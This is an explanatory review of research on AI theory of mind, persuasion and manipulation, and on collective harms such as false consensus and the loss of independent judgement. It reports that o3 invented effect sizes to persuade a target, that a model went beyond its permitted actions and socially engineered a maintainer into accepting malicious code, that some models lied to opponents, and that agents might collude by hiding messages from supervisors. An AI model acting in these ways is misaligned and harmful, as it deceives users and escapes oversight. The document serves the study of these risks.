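# Collective harms from AI that models and influences what people think

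## Theory of mind, manipulation and collective harm

Conversational AI systems can often infer what a person believes, wants and intends, and they can change it. The most direct danger is that a chatbot might deceive the person it is talking to or persuade them to make a bad decision, but groups could be harmed too. Societies depend on shared goods such as a common set of facts, trust between strangers and elections that reflect what voters think. AI that infers and shifts opinions at scale could damage these even if it did little to any one person. Some researchers expect mass manipulation, while others think the danger is overstated. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from psychology, where research on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think, began with apes and small children.

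### Reading other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in asking whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them yields predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videos of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the person wanted, but they conceded that she might only have recognised a familiar sequence and that they could not rule this out from the experiment, a doubt that also applies to current tests of AI.

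The false-belief task has been the standard test of theory of mind since the 1980s. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version adapted from earlier work by Wimmer and Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, where Sally left the marble. People's beliefs usually match the facts, so a child can often predict what someone will do from the facts alone, but here that gives the wrong answer. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, with an average age of about four and a half, 23 passed.

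Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Winnie Street, 2024), a workshop paper from Google Research, calls the number of mental states chained together in a thought its order of intentionality. "I think you believe that she knows" has three. Other researchers don't count the reasoner's own thought, so their numbers are one lower, which causes much confusion when people compare results.

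| Thought | Orders of intentionality | Order of theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| I think the marble is in the box | 1 | 0 |
| I think Sally believes it is in the basket | 2 | 1 |
| I think you believe that she knows | 3 | 2 |
| I think you believe that she knows what he wants | 4 | 3 |

AI systems now do well at first-order theory of mind and worse as beliefs are nested more deeply. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which each layer of belief rests on a different event, so that layers cannot be merged. When they had to answer at once, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% at first order and 20.0% at fourth order. Their fourth-order average rose to about 60% when they could reason at length first. People in a small pilot scored 6.7% at fourth order, though they could not reread the stories. Older tests overstated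 everyone's ability. In one, only 2.5% of the supposedly fourth-order questions had four layers resting on separate events. Using a mental model is a different skill from describing one, and results for it vary by task. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which a player must decide whether to tell a teammate something, ask, or stay quiet. Recent models matched people at acting on what others knew, and the best were nearly perfect when they could reason first. Some of the reasoning models also lied to opponents. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two AI players must pick the same word without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in two of three conditions, while most other models failed once the two players knew different things.

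*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies components in two openly available models that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same components respond to a photograph that has gone out of date and to a copied variable in a computer program. Injecting the signal from the photograph stories into the belief stories changed the model's answers as strongly as injecting the belief signal did. "Theory of mind" in AI is therefore best taken as a description of what a system does, with no claim about whether it understands or has inner experience. This description is enough for discussing harm, because a system that correctly predicts a false belief can exploit it regardless of how it makes the prediction.

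### Persuasion and manipulation

The risk begins when someone uses a model of another person's mental states to choose actions that will change those states, which researchers call planning theory of mind. Predicting a belief changes nothing by itself. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars, and a campaigner learns that one resident worries about parking. The campaigner can use this knowledge to persuade her, by showing her the parking plan, or to manipulate her, by inventing a plan that does not exist. Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deception or by bypassing the person's reasoning.

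*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws much the same line between rational persuasion and manipulation. It holds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, and that deception is a special case of manipulation. However, it treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, while the definitions above treat the two as separate. This difference matters when reading experiments, because a measured "persuasive effect" may include both rational persuasion and manipulation.

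The distinction is hard to apply in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that most people would call manipulative, including guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's. Some of these happen in full view of the target, so they fit poorly with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. The report calls the distinction contentious. The "bypasses reasoning" definition also has exceptions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people, though they do not seem to bypass reason. Trusting a credible person does bypass it, in the sense that you accept a statement without working through it,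 but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

The difficult cases for AI probably fall between honest persuasion and lying. Suppose a chatbot gives a resident five true reasons against closing the street and leaves out five equally good reasons for it. It hasn't lied, but she can check only the reasons it gave her.

### What a group can lose

Collective harm is damage to something a group has only as a group, such as shared facts, trust, independent judgement or fair elections. It can be severe even when each member is harmed only slightly, and it can occur even when nobody's opinion changes.

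People act on both first-order beliefs, which are about the world, and second-order beliefs, which are about what other people believe. "The street would be nicer without cars" is a first-order belief, and "most of my neighbours want to keep the cars" is a second-order one. Many people will voice an opinion only if they expect some others to share it.

Suppose the town has 1,000 adults and 700 privately want the street closed, but each of them will speak up only if she thinks at least 400 others agree. At first people guess the numbers about right, and they talk. Then the local online forum fills with posts against the closure, and everyone comes to think that only 200 residents support it, so the supporters go quiet. Their silence then seems to confirm the mistaken guess, since anyone who looks for supporters finds none. The council sees no demand and drops the plan, even though a confidential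 poll at any stage would have found 700 supporters.

Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each resident is harmed only slightly, by misjudging what the neighbours think. The main harm is that the town can no longer find out what its residents want, and adding up the individual harms leaves this out. It also affects residents who never opened the forum. An experiment that measured how much the posts changed people's own views on the street would show no effect.

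A system might silence residents with a crude flood of hostile posts, without modelling what anyone believes. A system with second-order theory of mind can represent what a resident believes about her neighbours' beliefs, and could use this to aim its messages at the people whose silence would matter most.

Honest persuasion can also hurt a group, because advice that improves each person's judgement can make the group's judgement worse. Suppose the argument depends on a question of fact, whether the shops would lose trade, and 101 residents vote on the answer. If each has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. (This is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet.) Now suppose all 101 ask the same chatbot, which is right 75% of the time, and adopt its answer.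 Each resident is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is now right only 75% of the time. Real neighbours are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so the true loss would be smaller than this.

All harm falls on individuals in the end, and here it falls on the residents who wanted a quieter street and didn't get one. But nobody could find that harm by examining the influenced people one at a time and asking whether each had been deceived, had changed her mind, or had consented to the conversation. Most tests of AI persuasion examine people this way.

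### Reconciling interests or winning

Street's paper considers how AI systems with theory of mind could help or harm groups. A system that can tell how a proposal will look to everyone involved might help them agree. Street imagines an assistant that helps people write a document together and suggests that one of them soften a comment because of how the others will take it. Another assistant helps negotiate a deal by choosing the right time to raise a contentious point, or the right people to raise it with. Both tasks require higher orders of intentionality, because the assistant has to track what the parties think about one another.

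Street acknowledges that this help could easily go wrong. More people and more layers of nested beliefs create more chances for error. Users may feel that the system has too much say in their affairs. An assistant that works for the good of the whole group will leave some members worse off than if they had looked after themselves. The most serious problem seems to be accountability. If the system bases a compromise on feelings that it inferred and nobody stated, the group has no record to check the compromise's fairness against.

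Theory of mind can also benefit only one side. In people, it is associated with cooperation, and children become more cooperative as theirs develops. But Street cites studies in which the ringleaders among school bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims.

Street's account of negotiation relies on computer simulations. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes software agents playing a board game in which players need chips of the right colours to reach a goal. Two rivals each offer a trade to a third player, who accepts the offer that benefits her most or rejects both. A zero-order agent learns by trial and error which offers succeed. A first-order agent works out what the others want, a second-order agent takes into account that the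 others may do the same, and so on up to fourth order.

The value of theory of mind depended on the setting. When the board and the goals never changed, a zero-order agent facing a zero-order rival gained 14.8 points from trading and a first-order agent gained 16.8, so trial and error did almost as well. When everything changed each round, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning brought further gains, at least against rivals who also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning added nothing. Street reports that scores rose up to the fifth order of intentionality, but by Street's own way of counting, third-order reasoning is the fourth order of intentionality, so the gains stop there. The error is small, but it could lead readers to conclude that deeper mind-reading always helps.

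The third player's results are even more relevant to collective harm. On the unchanging board, two zero-order rivals gained about 15.0 points each and the third player gained 21.4. With two second-order rivals, each rival gained 14.4 and the third player gained 28.1. Rivals who were equally good at theory of mind bid against each other, which benefited the third player they were trying to win over. Third-order reasoning, by contrast, helped only the agent that used it.

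In the simulations, the advantage was largest where one side could model others and its rival could not. This supports Street's worry about unequal access more than a general fear of the skill. Street warns that people who cannot get capable assistants, for personal, financial or political reasons, will lose out to those who can, and that existing inequities will grow. Governments could use the same advantage in diplomacy, and scammers could use it against anyone.

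The simulations cannot show much about manipulation, because the game does not allow it. Every player sees the whole board, and the third player never mistakes her own interests. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), an earlier study, is a little more realistic because it simulated negotiations in which the parties did not know everything about each other. First-order reasoning gave limited help, but second-order reasoning helped a great deal because it let agents think about how to communicate their interests. Human volunteers who negotiated with the software used second-order reasoning without prompting when the software could use it too.

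Street also raises the possibility that, because most people can follow only about five orders of intentionality, a system that went further might make decisions people could not understand. The test results from You and colleagues make this seem unlikely for a model that answers immediately. But they also describe a method in which the model first writes down who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then works out the nested beliefs. With this method, the four models averaged 81.0% at fifth-order theory of mind, which is six orders in Street's count. The stories were short and artificial, but the models' weakness at deeply nested beliefs may protect people less than their unaided scores suggest.

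### From individual risks to collective ones

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) divides the dangers into risks to users and risks among AI agents. Users face invasion of privacy and social engineering, since models can already infer a writer's age, education and social status from anonymised text. They also face deception and the risk of misplaced trust, which grows when a system seems to understand people. The risks among agents are exploitation of one system by another, conflicts that escalate beyond human control, and "collective misalignment", in which individually well-behaved agents behave badly as a group, for instance by hiding messages from their supervisors to collude.

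The division is useful but it has a gap. One half concerns people as individual users and the other concerns groups of machines. The town with the silent majority fits under neither heading, because its victim is a group of people. Nguyen comes near it in mentioning automated misinformation campaigns, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes nearer, with a warning that manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information systems. Harm to a group of people could arrive by at least five routes:

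- Better persuaders in few hands. If only some parties, companies or governments have the most persuasive systems, public debate tilts towards their views, even when every argument they make is honest.
- Loss of shared facts. People who have each come to believe a different account of events lose the common ground from which they could settle a disagreement.
- One owner steering many users. Whoever controls a popular chatbot can push a large part of the public in the same direction at once, and their errors then stop cancelling out.
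- A biased mediator. An AI system that drafts a group's common position can favour some members over others, and the group may take the draft for its own will.
- False consensus, an appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts that are not independent people. An AI swarm, meaning many AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that coordinate towards one goal and adapt to how people respond, could do to a country what the forum posts did to the town.

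## Do AI persuaders model the minds they change?

Most tests of theory of mind in AI consist of questions about a story, which a system can answer without acting on what it infers about anyone. A test of planning theory of mind has to require the system to change someone's mind, in a setting where it will nearly always fail unless it first finds out what that person knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built such a test, a chat game called MindGames, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Their results suggest that an AI system can be very persuasive with little planning theory of mind.

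### How the game works

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a policy question, such as how to regulate AI or whether a school should stop serving meat. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. In the AI scenario, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and chooses the proposal that best fits these preferences according to the facts it knows. The persuader knows all nine facts, while the target lacks four. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal.

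Moore and colleagues arranged the facts so that the persuader can win only by disclosing two of the four facts the target lacks and withholding the other two. A target that learns none of them keeps its first choice, while one that learns all four picks a third proposal, which the persuader does not want either.

In the paper's worked example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes all three attributes. Suppose each effect the target likes adds a point to a proposal's score and each effect it dislikes takes one away, and that the facts the target already has give C one point and the other proposals none.

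| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

After the first disclosure, A and C tie, and the target stays with C. The second disclosure puts A ahead. The persuader should stop there, because a persuader who goes on to describe B loses.

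The persuader wins this round without lying, and the target even ends up with a better proposal than the one it started with. But the target would have chosen B if it had known everything. The chatbot that gave a resident only the reasons against closing the street was selectively honest in the same way.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. If a persuader states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

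(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then hitting both necessary ones. The product peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* is six.

In the game's revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about these, work out which two facts would change the target's choice, and share only those. Moore and colleagues treat success in the hidden condition as the sign of planning theory of mind.

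### A target that ignores rhetoric

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal based on the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and charm or pressure could not change its choice. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 6% of about 200 games in the hidden condition, no better than chance, and 65% in the revealed condition. Human persuaders won 29% in the hidden condition and 22% in the revealed one. The human games came from the same group's earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). In that study, an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, also beat people when it could see the target's mental states and lost to them when it could not.

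o3 asked too little and disclosed too much. In the hidden condition it averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 disclosures per game, while people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures. A persuader who gives away that many facts will often give away a fatal one.

In one published transcript, o3 opened by praising proposal A for faster development and higher public trust. The target disliked both, but o3 sent three messages before it checked what the target valued. Once it knew, it claimed that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing" and that the other effects were much smaller. o3 had made these sizes up, since the game specifies only the direction of each effect. The target was a program and ignored them, but a person would have had no way to check them. Inventing them is manipulation by the definitions used here, yet the results would count a win obtained this way as persuasion.

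### People as targets

In the second experiment, people played the target. They received assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that suited those values best. In the third experiment, they kept their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. Nobody knew during the game whether the other player was a person or an AI.

| Target | Condition | o3 won | Human persuaders won |
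|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 did far better than chance against people in every condition, which is enough to support the paper's title. Its lead over human persuaders is less certain. In both hidden conditions with human targets (51% against 34%, and 43% against 37%) the difference could easily be luck, and only the revealed conditions gave o3 a statistically significant lead.

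The samples were also small. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not fit the target's values, because they could not tell what had changed the person's mind in those games. This removed about half of the finished games in the second experiment and about three-quarters of o3's in the third. That left o3 with 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones, so the 94% is 17 wins out of 18 revealed games. When they put the excluded games back, o3 still beat people in the revealed condition, but the gap between its own hidden and revealed results was no longer significant.

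o3 went from 6% to 51% in the hidden condition without learning to ask questions. In the second experiment it averaged only 0.4 questions per hidden game, so it asked nothing in at least three games out of five. It asked more in the revealed condition (2.2 per game), even though the answers were already on the screen.

Part of the explanation is that people volunteered what they wanted and asked about what they did not know, so o3 received much of the information it had failed to seek. A person might also give way to the other player when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program kept its first choice. Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to each conversation, and found that o3's messages in the hidden condition would have persuaded it only 2% of the time, the same rate as for human persuaders.

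In the second experiment, human targets made the same choice as the program would have in 61% of games, a different but equally good choice in 20%, and a better choice in 19%. They practically never chose worse, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that rhetoric fooled people where it could not fool the program.

The third experiment is more concerning because persuaders could also change what people valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which gives someone who cares about safety a reason to accept less of it. Both o3 and the human persuaders won far more often than their disclosures alone would explain. But Moore and colleagues measured people's initial values only through a survey, so they could not tell whether those values had changed or had been poorly estimated.

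### Associative and causal theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links outward cues to behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour, so one can ask what would happen if a particular belief changed. In the town with the street plan, a campaigner relying on associations might have noticed that talking about parking usually wins over drivers. A campaigner with a causal model would suspect that a particular driver objects because she believes the car park is closing too, ask her whether she believes it, and correct her if she does.

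On this account, people can use both kinds, while o3 has mainly the first. A persuader who can see the target's values on the screen only needs to match them to the available facts, but one who can't has to notice what it doesn't know. o3 hardly changed its behaviour between the two conditions. People also seem to use causal reasoning sparingly. When the targets were human, the human persuaders stopped asking many questions and relied on general arguments.

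Moore and colleagues concede that they cannot identify the mechanism from behaviour alone. o3 may have been poor at planning over several steps or at keeping track of what it had learned. It may have learned conversation from cooperative people and so done badly with a partner that broke the usual rules. Another AI model, GPT-4o, classified each message for the program and may have misclassified some. The random baseline also does not rule out simple strategies that need no theory of mind.

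A more specific explanation, which they also discuss, splits the task into finding out what the target thinks and calculating which facts would change its choice. o3 was bad at the first part and much better than people at the second. The human results also fit this explanation. People did no better when they could see the target's mental states, as one would expect if they struggled with the calculation. Center for Autonomy at UT Austin's *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025) describes a related failing in The Chameleon, a party game where players who know a secret word swap clues while one player who doesn't know it tries to guess it. AI systems guessed the word about 87% of the time when they didn't know it, but revealed too much when they gave clues. If o3 failed mostly because it talked when it should have asked, better training could probably fix the problem,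 and the case for a fundamental difference from human minds becomes weaker.

The experiments may also have let weak arguments succeed too easily. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish a central route, in which people examine an argument closely, from a peripheral route, in which they go by cues such as length or confidence. Moore and colleagues expect that people might out-persuade o3 when the target is thinking hard, because close readers should respond better to an argument tailored to them, but they did not test this. *ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark that could help, since it requires a model to infer a listener's state of mind over several turns and then persuade by whichever route the test specifies.

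o3 dates from April 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of MindGames on newer models. The nearest substitute is Ackerman's game of telling, asking or staying quiet, where recent models matched people at much the same decision that o3 got wrong. It would be unwise to assume that the 6% still holds.

### Changing beliefs without talking

An AI agent that can act can also change what someone believes by moving a file, timing an announcement or deciding who sees which document. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this by reversing the Sally-Anne story. The model has to bring about a given situation, for instance that Sally believes the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change the objects' state. The solution in this example is to let Sally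 see the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move it to the box.

Goals could include beliefs about beliefs, and the harder tasks combined up to three goals. Six models and 40 human volunteers attempted 600 tasks set in places such as a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the volunteers, who had first passed two easy tasks to show that they understood the game. But the models' success rates varied more from one setting to another than the volunteers' did, which may mean that the models rely partly on familiar wording.

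Every model did worse when the goal included a false belief. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for safety, but it is only weakly reassuring because the gap probably reflects difficulty and not reluctance. Planting a false belief is harder because the planner must control what a character does not see, and the volunteers did worse at it too. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, which succeeded on 350 of the 440 false-belief tasks, compared with 209 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The volunteers and the newer models were no worse at inducing beliefs about other people's beliefs than beliefs about objects. This matters for groups because anyone who wanted to silence the town's majority would need to plant beliefs about what other people believe.

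Ordinary question-and-answer tests would have missed some of this ability. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a matching story with questions about who believed what. GPT-5 failed the questions but completed the task in 74 of the false-belief cases, and passed the questions but failed the task in 62.

These results are consistent with MindGames. GPT-5 could see everything each character saw, so it never had to find out what anyone believed, and the characters went wherever it sent them. Its task was closer to the revealed condition, where o3 also beat people.

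Slater and colleagues gave the models their goals, so they did not test whether a model would try to influence someone unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw at least one case of this during its own work in the summer of 2026. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes how a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

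### Finding out what people want to hide

MindGames suggests that AI is weak at drawing out what people think, but other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen describes social deduction games with 16,000 people. Each person held secret information and had an incentive not to share it if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting it. The talk gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear, but the study's size and the players' incentive to stay quiet make the result hard to dismiss.

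*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment, in which 84 people used a chatbot built to influence them in ordinary conversation. The chatbot estimates the user's psychological state as they talk, picks a communication strategy to suit it, and rewrites its messages to hide their purpose. Even without the strategies, a chatbot that concealed its purpose obtained private information in 54.8% of cases. With them, it obtained about three times as much of the specific information it targeted. Users did not notice this, and they rated the chatbot that used the strategies as more empathetic and more trustworthy.

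Tact seems to matter when chatbots try to get personal information from users. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), chatbots instructed to collect personal details got users to give their names, ages and jobs, which people rarely told an ordinary chatbot. But users distrusted the chatbots that asked openly, and some probably gave false answers. A larger model extracted more details than a smaller one without seeming any less trustworthy.

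Modelling a person appears to help when the aim is to get information out of them. The MindGames program revealed nothing without a direct question, so o3's failure against it may be weak evidence of how well people can keep their thoughts from a chatbot.

### What personal information adds

If persuasion depended mainly on reading minds, an AI that knew more about someone should persuade them more. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found this pattern. In the study, 900 people debated an assigned topic online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received a short profile of the participant, including details such as age, gender, education and political leaning. GPT-4 with a profile had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without one (confidence interval 26% to 161%). The effect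 is smaller than that figure may suggest, since 81% higher odds would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Without the profile, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and not statistically significant.

Larger studies have found that personalization has much less effect. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write single political messages, some tailored to the reader's profile. The messages changed people's views, but the tailored ones worked no better than the rest. The best evidence on conversations comes from an AISI study that tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than one percentage point to the average effect. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies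 with information, had a much larger effect.

This is hard to reconcile with o3's jump from 6% to 65% when it could see the target's mental states. One likely reason for the difference is that someone's age and party only loosely predict what she thinks about a particular street, while the MindGames display listed what the target knew and wanted on the question under discussion. Another is that Moore and colleagues designed their first experiment so that general arguments would fail. In real politics, many people are missing the same facts, and a good general argument will reach most of them.

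The small effects in the large studies are therefore not necessarily an upper limit on the effect of personalization. They show that a demographic profile adds little to persuasion. A chatbot that stores months of conversation with a user may have information about which facts she is missing and what she worries about. That would put it closer to the revealed condition, but these studies did not test such a chatbot.

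### Is theory of mind the main danger?

The danger of mass persuasion seems to depend little on how well a system can read each person, although warnings about "theory-of-mind-enabled" manipulation imply that it grows with that ability. o3 changed people's choices while asking them almost nothing, and giving the AI personal profiles added little in the largest study. Such a system can use the same arguments on everyone. A popular chatbot could turn much of the town against closing the street, and leave its residents' judgements no longer independent, without knowing anything about them. A test or law that covered only systems that model their users would miss this harm.

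Modelling what each person thinks matters more for two other kinds of harm. The first is the loss of a shared argument. Suppose a system tells the driver about parking, the shopkeeper about trade and the parent about diverted traffic. Average opinion, which is what the personalisation studies measure, may move no further than it would with one message for all. But because each resident hears a different claim in private, people who know better can't tell which claims to answer in public, as they could if everyone had heard the same one.

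The second is the choice of whom to approach. Experiments on personalisation assign people to messages at random. This is the right way to compare messages, but it cannot show what a campaign would gain by choosing its targets. If 20 undecided residents will settle the vote on the street, knowing who they are would help a campaign far more than a slightly better argument, and a chatbot that the whole town confides in could identify them.

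## AI against expert human persuaders

A system that persuades without modelling its audience can use the same method on everyone, so its effect on a society depends on how well that method works. One way to judge this is to compare the system with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, all preregistered, meaning that the plans were recorded before data collection. Across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

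### The contests

In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

Ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion, for instance because people think harder the second time. Some participants therefore chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic instead. If people who talked to a persuader finish with an average rating of 58, and similar people who had the non-political chat finish at 50, the persuader's effect is eight percentage points. This is a difference in average agreement, not in votes, and it could mean that everyone moved eight points or that a few people moved much further.

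| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

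The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The table understates the benefit because its figure of 4.6 for the AI's lead pools several experiments. In the debaters' first experiment the lead was 6.0, so the fairer comparison is a fall from 6.0 to 4.1.

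Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best persuader, a coached debater, was four points behind the AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective, but total donations were not three times as high, because people also gave after the neutral chat. The ratio is also imprecise, since the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. But the AI clearly raised more, mostly because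 those who donated gave larger amounts.

### Why AI won

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

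Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive than people because it fits in more facts. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The restriction also changed length and speed, so this comparison alone cannot show which of the three matters. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, tested length and facts separately. Asking an AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening their effect, while telling it not to use evidence weakened the effect sharply.

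The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim but unable to type fast enough. The set-up may have exaggerated this handicap, because it stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply and disabled copying and pasting, whereas a real campaign can paste in prepared answers.

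The volume of text may also explain why earlier comparisons found little difference between AI and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage for either. In *This House Debates AI*, an openly available model won 51.2% of its debates against experienced debaters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude models with campaign-style videos and real political advertisements in experiments with over 10,000 people, and found that the chatbots were about as persuasive. The researchers instructed the chatbots to build rapport and show compassion. The chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, or a little over 50 per message, which is about the length at which the later systems lost their advantage.

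### More persuasive, less accurate

In the 2026 experiments, researchers told AI to argue with facts because an earlier study had found that this worked best. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, is the AISI study of 19 models that found little benefit from personal information. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology, moral reframing (presenting a proposal in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on sympathetic listening), did worse than the simple instruction.

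Training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind the most, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. By contrast, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

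Most of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims made under such conditions were inaccurate.

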